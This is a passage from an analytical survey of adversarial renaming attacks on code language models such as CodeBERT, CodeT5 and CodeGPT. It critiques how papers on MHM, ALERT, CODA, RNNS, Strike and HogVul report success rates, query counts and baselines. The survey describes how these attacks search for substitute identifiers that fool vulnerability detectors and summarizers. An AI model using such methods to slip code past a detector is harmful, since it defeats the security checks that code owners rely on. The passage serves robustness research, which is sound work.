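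Attacks get more attempts on longer programs. Tian and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.17) between a program's length and CODA's success, and they take this to mean that length has little effect on CODA's success. The correlation may partly reflect the extra names that CODA can try on a longer program.

### What "candidates per name" means

Even the size of the candidate pool is hard to compare. Yang and colleagues' ALERT attack generates 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable and keeps the 30 most similar to the original name. The pseudocode then merges the lists from all occurrences. If read literally, it could give a variable with eight occurrences up to 240 names. For five such variables, the greedy stage's maximum would be 1,200 queries, compared with 150 at 30 names per variable. Zhang and colleagues' RNNS paper describes the same pool as 60 names per variable.

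Descriptions of MHM's pool also differ. Yang and colleagues report that MHM's inventors suggest sampling 30 names per iteration, while the RNNS paper describes 1,500 words drawn at random from a fixed dictionary. Both may be right, if MHM draws 30 names at a time from a pool of 1,500. But someone who rebuilt MHM with only 30 names in total would have a much weaker attack.

RNNS's own figure of 60 is per step, so one variable can take up to 360 trials. RNNS draws substitute names from real variables in the dataset and keeps only those whose vectors are close to the original name's and whose lengths differ from the original's by less than four characters.

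Two attacks can report the same number of candidate names, such as 30, but choose them differently. CODA and Strike both start from a random sample of 256 other programs. CODA keeps the 64 most similar to the target and takes names from those. Strike keeps the 32 least similar, which Duan and colleagues expect to make the substitutions more damaging, and then picks the 30 names closest to each original identifier.

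### Where MHM's limit came from

Yang and colleagues set the limit of 100 iterations for MHM themselves. They report that the original MHM paper gives no standard value and that each iteration takes many queries, so they looked for a limit that would keep the experiment practical. In a pilot on 5% of the vulnerability test data, they found that over 95% of the successes came within the first 100 iterations.

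This is more justification than most papers offer for a stopping rule, but the pilot was small. Five percent of Devign's test set is about 137 functions, of which CodeBERT would classify about 87 correctly. At MHM's 35.66% success rate in the main experiment, about 31 attacks would have succeeded. The 95% figure is probably based on a few dozen successes, only one or two of which came after 100 iterations. Yang and colleagues also don't mention how far beyond 100 iterations the pilot ran. If it stopped at 150, it would have missed any attacks that need 500 iterations to succeed.

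The pilot covered one task in one language. Yang and colleagues then applied the limit to clone detection in Java and authorship attribution in Python, after extending MHM to handle those languages. The pilot provides no evidence about whether the limit is adequate for those tasks.

### Query counts on a scale from 0 to 1

Yang and colleagues counted ALERT's queries but did not publish the numbers. They plotted them as bars on a scale from 0 to 1, without explaining what 1 stands for, and gave the reduction relative to MHM in the text. The full attack used about half as many queries as MHM, which could mean an average of about 500 against MHM's 1,000, or about 1,260 against 2,500. Only the first ALERT average would fit within a limit of 1,000 queries.

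The percentage is also ambiguous because it pools three tasks and two victim models, and Yang and colleagues don't say how they combined the results. Adding up all the queries would give the 4,000 clone pairs far more weight than the 132 authorship files, while averaging six separate percentages would give each task equal weight.

Later papers adopted the same kind of plot. Tian and colleagues cite ALERT as their precedent for normalising, and report that CODA makes 78.58% fewer queries than ALERT on CodeBERT, 75.31% fewer on GraphCodeBERT and 70.09% fewer on CodeT5. These figures can't be combined with ALERT's halving of MHM's queries to compare CODA with MHM, because the halving is pooled over three tasks and two victims, while each CODA figure covers five tasks on one victim. Duan and colleagues also normalise the queries in their main comparison, though they print Strike's raw averages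 elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues report raw average query counts for every attack and victim, as do Jha and Reddy. These are much more useful, but they still need careful reading. Jha and Reddy's average of 26.43 queries, for CodeBERT translating C# into Java, is too low to include one ranking query per token, because their appendix puts the average C# function at 46.16 tokens. The count must either leave out the ranking or treat a batch of masked programs as one query. They also describe the figure both as the average per sample and as the number needed for a successful attack, which are different averages whenever some attacks fail.

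CODA may also need another kind of query that its reported count leaves out. It borrows names only from training programs that the victim classifies correctly, which requires running the victim on those programs first. Classifying Devign's whole training set once would take 21,854 runs, or about 12.5 per attacked function. That is small next to an average in the hundreds, and Tian and colleagues don't mention whether they count these runs.

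*HogVul* introduces another measure, the success rate divided by the number of queries. This is the reciprocal of queries per success, so it also depends on where failed searches stop. HogVul scores best on it in six of nine settings. The proceedings version leaves the values to an appendix and gives no query counts from which to calculate them.

Comparing raw query averages across tasks can also mislead, because an easily fooled victim model raises the success rate and lowers the query count at once, as happened with MHM on summarization. Zhang and colleagues argue that extra queries don't explain RNNS's success, since its highest success rate, 89.45%, came with its lowest average, 344 queries. An easily fooled victim could also explain that result, and their data can't show what RNNS would have achieved on the same victim with fewer queries.

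### Percentage points and percentages

A rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% is a gain of 10 percentage points, or a relative gain of 50%. Attack papers report both kinds of gain, usually with the same "%" sign.

Yang and colleagues report differences in percentage points. ALERT's gains of 17.96%, 7.74% and 16.51% over MHM on CodeBERT are subtractions, and as relative gains they would be 50%, 39% and 86%. In one sentence they mix points and relative gains, giving the greedy stage's improvements over MHM as 13.76%, 15.71% and 11.01%. The first and third are points, but the second is relative, since clone detection went from 20.05% to 23.20%, a difference of 3.15 points. Their results table has the correct figure.

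Huang and colleagues report that ITGen improves the success rate by 47.98% over ALERT and 69.70% over BeamAttack. They don't specify in the abstract whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, but they are very probably relative. If they were in percentage points, ITGen would have to succeed on at least 69.70% of inputs on average, and it succeeded on 20.65% when Duan and colleagues ran it on clone detection. With a relative gain of 47.98%, ITGen's success rate would be 29.6% if ALERT's were 20%, or 88.8% if ALERT's were 60%. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell how many more inputs ITGen fools.

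Headline gains look quite different once both versions are side by side:

| Comparison | Success rates | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT over MHM, CodeBERT, average | 39.06% and 24.99% | 14.1 | 56% |
| ALERT over MHM, GraphCodeBERT, clones | 7.96% and 3.42% | 4.5 | 133% |
| CODA over CARROT, average | 72.5% and 38.6% | 34.0 | 88% |
| CODA over ALERT, average | 72.5% and 42.1% | 30.5 | 73% |
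| HogVul over ALERT, average | 87.5% and 61.1% | 26.4 | 43% |
| Strike over CODA, vulnerabilities, average | 98.54% and 93.32% | 5.2 | 6% |

In percentage points, CODA leads ALERT by 30.5 and HogVul leads it by 26.4. The gap looks much larger in the abstracts because CODA's reports a relative gain over ALERT (72.51%), while HogVul's reports its lead over its baselines in points (26.05). Relative gains are largest when the baseline attack rarely succeeds, as with GraphCodeBERT on clones. When the baseline already succeeds on most inputs, a gain looks small in either form. Strike's lead over CODA is 5.2 points, which reduces the share of inputs that survive the attack from 6.7% to 1.5%.

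*HogVul*'s headline figure also seems to contain a small error. It is the mean of a 26.37-point lead over ALERT and a 25.72-point lead over DIP, an attack that inserts dead code. Averaging the printed success rates gives 25.27 for the lead over DIP, so 25.72 is probably a typo for 25.27. The corrected headline figure would be 25.8, which makes no practical difference.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that RNNS beats ALERT and MHM on both effectiveness and efficiency "in all cases". RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 victim models, but the lowest query count on only eight.

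### Which attacks serve as baselines

An attack's reported gain also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Yang and colleagues compared ALERT only with MHM, because MHM needs no gradients and had done far better than other black-box methods. They gave MHM ALERT's own pool of natural-looking names. This makes the comparison of the two searches fairer, but their success rates for MHM are for a modified version of the published attack.

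Jha and Reddy compare CodeAttack with two attacks designed for English text, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. They chose these because CodeAttack works on the parts of code that people read, as text attacks do, and because earlier attacks on code focused on classification. In one of their examples, TextFooler replaces the Java-like keywords `public override void` with "audiences revoked canceling". Beating a method that does this to source code reveals little about how CodeAttack would fare against ALERT.

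HogVul combines renaming with structural rewrites, but its two baselines are ALERT, which only renames, and DIP, which only inserts dead code. CODA would have been a closer match, since it had combined renaming with structural changes three years earlier. The CODA and RNNS papers both appeared in 2023, and neither includes the other's attack. ALERT is the only baseline for which the CODA, RNNS, ITGen, HogVul and Strike papers all report results.

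Duan and colleagues ran each baseline only on the tasks its released code could handle. ITGen's public code covers only clone detection, so they tested it only there, although Huang and colleagues report results for it on both understanding and generation tasks. BeamAttack's code needs a dataset with identifiers already sorted by statement type, and the release lacks the program that sorts them, so Duan and colleagues couldn't use it on their vulnerability data. CODA needs examples with a different label, which summarization doesn't have. Duan and colleagues therefore compared Strike with four baselines on clone detection and two on each of the other tasks. Strike's wide margins on those other tasks might have been narrower against the full set of baselines.

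Researchers can instead adapt the old code. Yang and colleagues extended MHM beyond C, and Tian and colleagues extended CARROT from C and C++ to Java and Python. This fills the gaps in a results table, but a poor score may reflect the adaptation rather than the attack.

New attacks also tend to get more tuning than old ones. Tian and colleagues set CODA's parameters in a preliminary experiment, and Zhang and colleagues chose RNNS's six steps after small trials. Duan and colleagues tested a range of settings for Strike on clone detection and found that larger values barely raised its success rate but sometimes multiplied its queries by two to four. Tian's and Duan's teams ran their baselines with the recommended settings. If different settings would also let old attacks use far fewer queries with almost no loss of success, a new attack could look like a better algorithm just because its defaults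 were well chosen.

### Accuracies and datasets that don't quite fit

Clean accuracy is among the better-reported settings. The CODA and RNNS papers list the same accuracies as the ALERT paper, to two decimal places, for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on Devign and BigCloneBench. The three groups probably attacked the same checkpoints, which would remove one major difference between their results. Some of the figures may instead have been copied from the ALERT paper. In the CODA paper, Tian and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the models themselves, but separate training runs rarely agree so closely.

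The authorship attribution figures are more puzzling. Yang and colleagues give CodeBERT's accuracy as 90.35% on 132 test files, but no whole number of correct files produces that figure, since 119 would make 90.15% and 120 would make 90.91%. It may be an average over several runs. Zhang and colleagues report 82.57% on the same number of files, which matches 109 correct. Yang and colleagues' success rates also use 109 as their denominator, so the roughly ten files that seemed to be missing from it may be ones CodeBERT misclassified, not ones without variables.

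The RNNS paper doesn't define eligible inputs, but the same arithmetic indicates which ones it used. Its success rates for authorship correspond to 80 of 109 files for CodeBERT, 82 of 102 for GraphCodeBERT and 84 of 117 for CodeT5. These denominators equal the numbers of files that each victim model classified correctly.

The Strike paper leaves unclear which dataset its vulnerability results come from. Duan and colleagues name the Juliet test suite as their source, but their split of 21,854 training and 2,732 test functions matches Devign's, as does CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76%. Two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to match on all three figures by chance. They compiled and ran altered functions inside Juliet's source files, which suggests that the programs came from Juliet and the statistics didn't. But they also count 1,742 eligible functions, which is 63.76% of 2,732, so the error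 can't be confined to one table of dataset sizes. Until someone resolves this, Strike's vulnerability results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

Devign itself varies in the telling. Yang and colleagues count 27,318 functions from its two projects, while *HogVul* gives more than 48,000.

### Repeated runs

Several of these attacks make random choices, so a second run can give a different success rate. Tian and colleagues averaged ten runs, as did the HogVul team, and Duan and colleagues averaged three. Only Duan and colleagues describe a significance test, which compares Strike with each baseline input by input and corrects for the number of comparisons. Strike's lead over the strongest baseline was statistically significant in all nine combinations of task and model.

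None of the three groups mentions training a new victim model for each run. Repeating the search on one checkpoint shows how much the result varies with randomness in the search, but not how much it would vary with another checkpoint of the same model. An average without a spread shows neither kind of variation. There is also some doubt about what CODA's averages cover, because the success rates it reports for ALERT exactly match those in ALERT's own paper on all three shared tasks.

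### Victims from 2020 and 2021

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT came out in 2020, and CodeT5 and CodeGPT in 2021. HogVul and Strike were both published in 2026, but all the victim models in HogVul's experiments and in Strike's main comparison still come from these four. There is a good reason to keep using them, since comparing a new attack with an old one requires testing both on the same models. However, the results then describe models with at most a few hundred million parameters, each fine-tuned for a single task.

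Duan and colleagues also tested two newer victim models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on vulnerability detection, with CODA as the only baseline. Against the Qwen model, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of eligible inputs with an average of 806 queries, while CODA succeeded on 96.18% with an average of 1,549. They counted queries the same way as for the older models.

These results don't show that larger code models are just as fragile in general. The Qwen model has about twelve times as many parameters as CodeBERT, but its clean accuracy on a task with two possible answers was only about 62%, slightly below CodeBERT's. A classifier that is wrong this often without an attack is probably unsure about many of its correct answers, which makes them easy for an attack to change. A harder test would use a large model that performs its task well.

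The same number of queries takes more computation on a larger victim model. One classification by a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes roughly twelve times as much computation as one by CodeBERT, so 806 queries to the Qwen model take about as much as 9,700 to CodeBERT. For models that write long answers, the amount of computation also depends on the length of each answer. *XOXO*, the attack on AI coding assistants, at least caps its number of queries in advance.

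## Attacks compared side by side by one team

Success rates are easier to compare when one team runs all the attacks on the same data and checkpoints. Du and colleagues did this in 2023 with five attacks, three victim models and three tasks. Chen and colleagues list six empirical studies on the security of code models, and only the Du study compares several adversarial attacks across tasks and models.

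### Five attacks on the same inputs

Du and colleagues started from twelve published attacks. They dropped three that need gradients and one that edits whole classes. Of the remaining eight, they could run MHM, ACCENT, ALERT and WIR-Random directly. The other four rewrite program structure in similar ways, so the team merged their common rewrites into one attack, StyleTransfer. The StyleTransfer results are therefore not results for any previously published attack.

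Du and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, the most cited model of each main architecture. They ran every attack against every model on 4,000 test inputs for each of three tasks: clone detection on BigCloneBench, vulnerability detection on OWASP and summarization on CodeSearchNet. This made 180,000 runs before exclusions. They report attacking over 150,000 programs with over 100 million queries, but the 150,000 is a count of runs, since the study has at most 12,000 different inputs.

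Within each task, all five attacks faced the same checkpoints and drew on the same test inputs. Du and colleagues skipped inputs that the victim already got wrong and set the number of candidate names to 30 wherever an attack had such a setting. They didn't impose a common query cap, and the attacks kept their own sources of names and their own stopping rules:

| Attack | What it tries | When a failed search stops |
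|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names | After 100 iterations of 30 names |
| WIR-Random | Random names | After 30 names per identifier |
| ACCENT | Names close in meaning to the original | After 30 names per identifier |
| ALERT | Names a pre-trained model predicts from context | After 30 names per identifier and at least 10 genetic rounds |
| StyleTransfer | Eight kinds of rewrite, mostly structural | After 500 variants |

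WIR-Random and MHM both use 30 candidate names, but in different ways. WIR-Random tries 30 names for each identifier before moving to the next. If MHM draws a fresh 30 at every iteration, its limit of 100 iterations allows 3,000 trials, or about 600 for each variable in a function with five. Du and colleagues credit that limit to the MHM paper, although it came from ALERT's developers. They also removed ACCENT's limit on how many identifiers it may rename, so it could rename more than the original version.

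### What each success cost

The averages below cover all nine combinations of victim model and task. The last three columns cover only CodeBERT and show the number of queries per successful attack, calculated by dividing AMQ by the success rate.

| Attack | Average success rate | Average AMQ | Per success, clones | Per success, vulnerabilities | Per success, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4,000 | 3,300 | 420 |
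| WIR-Random | 38.77% | 213 | 700 | 1,500 | 110 |
| ACCENT | 36.40% | 160 | 900 | 760 | 56 |
| ALERT | 20.32% | 1,946 | 15,600 | 64,000 | 1,200 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.12% | 446 | 119,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |

WIR-Random is the best choice for collecting adversarial examples for retraining on clone detection, and ACCENT is the best choice on the other two tasks. MHM fools CodeBERT on more inputs than either, but it needs four to eight times as many queries per success as the most efficient attack. ALERT needs many queries per success on all three tasks.

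This division only makes sense if AMQ averages over all attacked inputs, including failures. Du and colleagues don't say so, but StyleTransfer's figures confirm it. In all nine combinations, its AMQ is slightly higher than the failures alone would produce at 500 queries each, and the excess implies that a successful search took about 30 to 75 queries. So most of StyleTransfer's successes came early, and a limit well below 500 would have greatly reduced its query count while losing few successes.

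WIR-Random has a higher overall average than ACCENT only because of summarization. On the two classification tasks, ACCENT averages 31.3% and WIR-Random 25.7%. ALERT also drops to last place on those two tasks, averaging 9.4% compared with StyleTransfer's 9.7%.

### Does more success take more queries?

Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates often need more queries, but their averages barely support this. ALERT makes the most queries and has the second-lowest success rate, while ACCENT makes the fewest and succeeds three times as often as StyleTransfer. The rank correlation between average success rate and average number of queries is −0.1, although five attacks are too few to establish much either way.

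They also make the stronger claim that the most successful attack "usually queries PTMCs for the most times" (PTMCs are pre-trained models of code). This is true in only one of the nine combinations, summarization with PLBART. In the other eight, ALERT makes the most queries and is never the most successful. ACCENT is the most successful attack against PLBART on clone detection and vulnerability detection, where it also makes the fewest queries of the five attacks.

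A single attack's results across different victims show an even clearer pattern in the opposite direction. When MHM's nine results are sorted from highest success rate to lowest, the query counts rise, with only the last two swapped. This happens because the attack stops once it succeeds, so few searches run to the end against a weak victim.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the drop in MHM's AMQ against CodeBERT, from 1,884 on clone detection to 395 on summarization. If each failure took 3,000 queries, the higher success rate alone would have lowered the average to about 780. The rest of the drop would then come from successful attacks needing fewer queries, about 220 each instead of 630.

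Program length complicates this further. Du and colleagues found that query counts rise with the number of identifiers on all three tasks, and that success rates generally do too. Longer programs therefore lead to fewer failed attacks, but each failure takes more queries, so the net effect on AMQ depends on the attack and the victim model. The same attack can look both stronger and less efficient on a data set of longer functions.

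There may still be a real trade-off. A larger budget can only add to an attack's successes, and some searches surely use extra queries better than others. Measuring this would require varying each attack's budget, which Du and colleagues didn't do.

### Which models and tasks are less robust?

The five attacks' success rates averaged 52.25% on summarization, 24.39% on clone detection and 22.62% on vulnerability detection. Du and colleagues infer that models are less robust on generation tasks. But success meant a BLEU score of zero on summarization and a changed label on the other two tasks, and there is no common scale for comparing how serious those outcomes are.

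Summaries that already scored zero before the attack can explain only a small part of MHM's success at attacking summarization on CodeGPT. Du and colleagues don't mention removing these summaries, though Duan and colleagues later did, and each would normally count as a success on the first variant that any attack tried. StyleTransfer succeeded on only 6.71% of inputs to CodeGPT, so at most about 7% can have started at zero, and MHM's 87.11% must be almost entirely real changes in wording. The possible share is larger for CodeBERT, where StyleTransfer succeeded on 29.97%.

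In another experiment in the study, Du and colleagues let MHM rename at most three identifiers, all from one kind of statement or from the method's name and parameters. Renaming the method and its parameters succeeded on 88.81% of summarization inputs, and no other location exceeded 36%, which suggests that the changes come mainly from those names. A method's name is often close to a one-line summary of it, so a summarizer that relies on the name will usually do well but will be easy to fool by renaming. Whether that is a robustness failure depends on how much of the information needed for a correct summary was only in the name.

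Attacks on clone detection succeeded most often when they changed names in `for` loops (26.05%), and attacks on vulnerability detection when they changed names in `if` statements (21.07%). Only 741 of the 4,000 clone inputs had a suitable `for` loop, while all 4,000 had a method to rename, so the success rates come from different sets of programs. If functions with loops are longer or harder to classify, some of the difference comes from the functions rather than the location of the names.

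Du and colleagues also conclude that CodeGPT generally resists attacks better than the other two victims. It had the lowest success rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and task. However, they later ran ALERT and their own BeamAttack on three more data sets, and CodeGPT's advantage disappeared:

| ALERT's success rate | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, BigCloneBench | 14.48% | 6.59% | 9.10% |
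| Clones, Code Jam | 6.85% | 20.42% | 36.67% |
| Vulnerabilities, OWASP | 4.23% | 4.75% | 17.28% |
| Vulnerabilities, Juliet (Java) | 0.14% | 0.27% | 0.78% |
| Summaries, CodeSearchNet | 48.58% | 23.50% | 54.37% |
| Summaries, TL-CodeSum | 31.87% | 52.66% | 55.27% |

CodeBERT was the most resistant victim on all three new data sets, and the victims ranked in the same order under BeamAttack on those data sets. So the original ranking applies to the particular checkpoints and data tested rather than to the architectures in general. The claim about generation tasks has better support, since summarization again had the highest success rates for each victim, although success was still defined differently for that task.

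Success rates for the same task may not be comparable if the data come from different sources. In the table, ALERT fooled PLBART on 9% of clone pairs from one source and 37% from another, even though the same team ran both tests with the same code and the same kind of model.

Du and colleagues developed BeamAttack in this study, so they were testing their own method. They used their results on statement types to decide which names BeamAttack should try first. Those results came from the same inputs they then used to test BeamAttack, which could have given it an unfair advantage over ALERT. The new data sets largely remove this concern, because BeamAttack's success rate on them averaged 28.6%, compared with 22.8% for ALERT. BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all 18 combinations of victim model and data set, old and new.

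### Later comparisons

The most useful follow-up is *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (2025), in which Wen, Hu and colleagues separated the effect of the search algorithm from that of the names it can choose. They took the search rules from MHM, RNNS, CodeAttack and ALERT, ran ALERT's greedy and genetic stages separately, and added a beam search and PWVS, which re-ranks the variables after every rename. Each search chose from the same pool of 30 context-based names per variable. They attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on authorship attribution, clone detection, vulnerability detection and classifying programs by the exercise they solve.

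Wen and colleagues' printed query counts are almost certainly a hundred times too large, perhaps because a script formatted them as percentages. MHM's printed average for CodeBERT on authorship is 224,206, but 100 iterations of 30 names allow only 3,000 queries per file. CodeBERT classified 109 authorship files correctly, and dividing MHM's average by 100 and multiplying by 109 gives a total of 244,385 queries, a whole number to within rounding. The same calculation gives a whole number for every other search on those files. It also shows that the averages cover all attacked files, although Wen and colleagues define the count as the queries used to generate successful examples.

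With that correction, the averages over all victims and tasks are:

| Search | Success rate | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 49.28% | 1,552 |
| PWVS | 46.13% | 314 |
| Beam | 46.10% | 439 |
| CodeAttack | 46.03% | 1,346 |
| RNNS | 45.76% | 263 |
| Greedy | 45.14% | 249 |
| MHM | 38.00% | 1,775 |

Five of the seven searches have success rates within one percentage point of each other, though their query counts differ by a factor of five. The genetic search's success rate is about four points higher than the greedy search's, but it makes six times as many queries. MHM, the most successful attack in Du and colleagues' study, has the lowest success rate here and makes the most queries.

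Wen and colleagues also report a 26.19% success rate for a purely random search, but it made only about 8 queries per input. That low rate is therefore weak evidence of how random search would perform with the hundreds of queries the other attacks had.

A joint comparison can also show whether attacks succeed on the same inputs. Wen and colleagues calculated this and concluded that MHM finds more unique examples than the other searches, but that can't be true for authorship and exercise classification. MHM succeeded on fewer inputs than the others on both tasks, so it must have fewer unique successes in each pairwise comparison. Their figures make sense if one swaps the rows and columns. MHM then adds only 1–3% to what any other search finds on those tasks. On vulnerability detection, it adds about 20% to what most of them find.

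The other recent comparisons come from teams presenting their own attacks, so in each one the new method has had more attention than its rivals. The *XOXO* (2025) team fine-tuned each victim model five times with different random seeds and ran every attack on all five checkpoints, which captures variation that a study with one checkpoint per model and task can't measure. They chose WIR-Random as a baseline because of its strong results in Du and colleagues' study, and ran it beside ALERT, MHM and RNNS. On vulnerability detection, WIR-Random again made few queries, fewer than the team's own search on two of the three victims, but its success rate was up to 28.36 points lower.

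*XOXO* also tested a version of its search that learns beforehand which replacement names work well. This version averaged 46 queries per input against CodeT5+ on vulnerability detection. The learning step used 1,000 training and 100 validation examples and made its own queries to the victim model. Someone attacking only a few functions would have to count those queries too.

When Duan and colleagues compared Strike with four older attacks, ALERT did better than BeamAttack on clone detection (17.85% to 14.16%) and on summarization (48.44% to 37.26%), the reverse of what the BeamAttack paper had reported. The ranking by query count also changed with the task. CODA was among the attacks that used the fewest queries on clone detection, but it used the most on vulnerability detection, where ALERT used the fewest. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) covers ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random on the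 same three victim models that Du and colleagues used, but it is about how natural the altered programs look.

### Why MHM came first

Du and colleagues attribute MHM's high success rate to its random names, which can be unlike anything in the victim model's training data. Wen and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. When they replaced the context-based names with random strings, MHM's success rate rose from 38.0% to 45.6%, while the greedy search stayed at about 45%. Random names therefore probably account for part of MHM's lead over ALERT in the earlier study. MHM's attacks also changed the code more than ALERT's did.

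Names can't be the whole explanation, though, because WIR-Random also used random names and finished 19 points behind MHM. The two attacks differ in their search rules and budgets. MHM could make up to 3,000 queries on any input, while WIR-Random averaged no more than 283 for any combination of victim and task.

The published figures put a limit on how well MHM could have done with a smaller budget. Suppose that it had fooled CodeBERT on a share *S* of clone inputs within 250 queries. Those inputs took at most 250 queries each and the rest at most 3,000, so the average can't have exceeded

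250 · *S* + 3,000 · (1 − *S*).

The actual average was 1,884, so *S* was at most 41% and may have been much lower. WIR-Random reached 35.00% on the same victim and task with an average of 248 queries, so either attack could have been ahead at that budget. Du and colleagues released their code, and rerunning both attacks with a cap of 250 queries would show which one is ahead.

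## The same attack measured by different groups

In Du and colleagues' comparison of five attacks, MHM had the highest average success rate and ALERT the second lowest, but in ALERT's own paper, ALERT was ahead on every task. The two tables below give results for both attacks from papers that ran them on the same data or the same pre-trained models. They leave out the CODA paper because its ALERT figures match the original ones exactly and may not be a new measurement.

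| ALERT: data | Victim | Measured by | Clean score | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, BigCloneBench | CodeBERT | Yang and colleagues | 96.97% | 27.79% | — |
| | CodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 96.97% | 28.67% | 2,155 |
| | CodeBERT | Du and colleagues | 96.32% | 14.48% | 2,264 |
| | CodeBERT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 97.27% | 11.07% | — |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Yang and colleagues | 97.36% | 7.96% | — |
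| | GraphCodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 97.36% | 10.40% | 1,467 |
| | CodeGPT | Du and colleagues | 96.52% | 6.59% | 2,596 |
| | CodeGPT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 96.77% | 13.02% | — |
| | CodeGPT | Duan and colleagues | 96.52% | 12.49% | — |
| Vulnerabilities, Devign | CodeBERT | Yang and colleagues | 63.76% | 53.62% | — |
| | CodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 63.76% | 52.29% | 1,080 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Yang and colleagues | 63.65% | 76.95% | — |
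| | GraphCodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 63.65% | 74.29% | 622 |
| | CodeT5 | Zhang and colleagues | 67.02% | 76.66% | 721 |
| Vulnerabilities, OWASP | CodeBERT | Du and colleagues | 98.70% | 4.23% | 2,719 |
| | CodeBERT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 98.90% | 1.67% | — |
| Vulnerabilities, Juliet (C) | CodeBERT | Duan and colleagues | 63.76% | 50.49% | — |
| | CodeT5 | Duan and colleagues | 63.62% | 76.36% | — |
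| Authorship, Code Jam | CodeBERT | Yang and colleagues | 90.35% | 35.78% | — |
| | CodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 82.57% | 34.98% | 683 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Yang and colleagues | 89.48% | 61.47% | — |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 77.27% | 58.82% | 1,227 |
| Summaries, CodeSearchNet | CodeBERT | Du and colleagues | 18.75 | 48.58% | 566 |
| | CodeBERT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 18.72 | 39.43% | — |
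| | CodeBERT | Duan and colleagues | 18.75 | 62.50% | — |
| | CodeGPT | Du and colleagues | 15.36 | 23.50% | 938 |
| | CodeGPT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 14.78 | 31.28% | — |
| | CodeGPT | Duan and colleagues | 19.68 | 39.91% | — |

"Zhang and colleagues" here refers to the RNNS team. The clean score is BLEU-4 for summaries and accuracy for other tasks, except that Du and colleagues and *Evaluate-and-Purify* report F1 (which combines precision and recall) for clone detection. A dash means there is no raw query average.

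In the MHM table, Yang and colleagues' rows are for their variant of MHM, which draws its names from ALERT's pool.

| MHM: data | Victim | Measured by | Clean score | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, BigCloneBench | CodeBERT | Yang and colleagues (variant) | 96.97% | 20.05% | — |
| | CodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 96.97% | 39.66% | 972 |
| | CodeBERT | Du and colleagues | 96.32% | 47.13% | 1,884 |
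| | CodeBERT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 97.27% | 36.59% | — |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Yang and colleagues (variant) | 97.36% | 3.42% | — |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 97.36% | 9.58% | 491 |
| Vulnerabilities, Devign | CodeBERT | Yang and colleagues (variant) | 63.76% | 35.66% | — |
| | CodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 63.76% | 50.51% | 862 |
| Vulnerabilities, OWASP | CodeBERT | Du and colleagues | 98.70% | 57.12% | 1,877 |
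| | CodeBERT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 98.90% | 41.94% | — |
| Authorship, Code Jam | CodeBERT | Yang and colleagues (variant) | 90.35% | 19.27% | — |
| | CodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 82.57% | 64.70% | 775 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Yang and colleagues (variant) | 89.48% | 32.11% | — |
| | GraphCodeBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 77.27% | 75.49% | 632 |
| Summaries, CodeSearchNet | CodeGPT | Du and colleagues | 15.36 | 87.11% | 757 |
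| | CodeGPT | *Evaluate-and-Purify* | 14.78 | 92.25% | — |

ALERT's results agree most closely between Yang's team and Zhang's. The two teams report identical clean accuracies on Devign and BigCloneBench, so they probably attacked the same checkpoints, and their success rates for ALERT on these datasets differ by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues reused the baselines' source code. So a second group running the same code on what is probably the same model can expect a success rate within about three points of the first group's.

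### Half the success rate on the same clone pairs

Du and colleagues measured 14.48% for CodeBERT on clone detection, about half of what the other two groups found. The groups may have used different data, different checkpoints, different names for ALERT to try, or different code for the attack.

The data can't explain the drop, because Du and colleagues used the same sample of BigCloneBench as Yang and colleagues, with the same number of test pairs. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because a success rate of 28% on nearly 3,900 eligible pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points.

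The checkpoints differ. CodeBERT's clean scores are only about half a point apart, but clean accuracy is a poor guide to a checkpoint's robustness to attack. Yang and colleagues' GraphCodeBERT was slightly more accurate than their CodeBERT at clone detection, yet ALERT fooled GraphCodeBERT on 7.96% of inputs and CodeBERT on 27.79%. However, these are two different pre-trained models, not two checkpoints of the same model.

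An experiment in the RNNS paper isolates the weights better. Yang and colleagues had hardened their CodeBERT victims by fine-tuning them on ALERT's adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues then attacked the hardened models:

| CodeBERT victim | MHM, original weights | MHM, hardened weights | RNNS, original weights | RNNS, hardened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 39.66% | 28.17% | 46.50% | 12.90% |
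| Vulnerabilities, Devign | 50.51% | 92.23% | 69.18% | 95.37% |
| Authorship | 64.70% | 43.26% | 73.39% | 51.88% |

On Devign, the hardened model was far easier to fool than the original. Yang and colleagues had reported that it classified 88.11% of ALERT's earlier adversarial examples correctly, but those examples were generated against the old weights, and a fresh search easily found new ones. A change of weights alone can shift MHM's success rate by more than 40 points on one dataset. Adversarial fine-tuning changes a model much more than retraining it with another random seed, and it may also have changed which inputs were eligible. Still, a different checkpoint could plausibly account for the whole of ALERT's 13-point drop.

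A tougher CodeBERT in Du and colleagues' study can't alone explain the difference, because MHM succeeded more often there (47.13%) than in the RNNS paper (39.66%). Their checkpoint might resist ALERT's natural-looking names and be weak against random ones, but the query counts suggest a more ordinary explanation.

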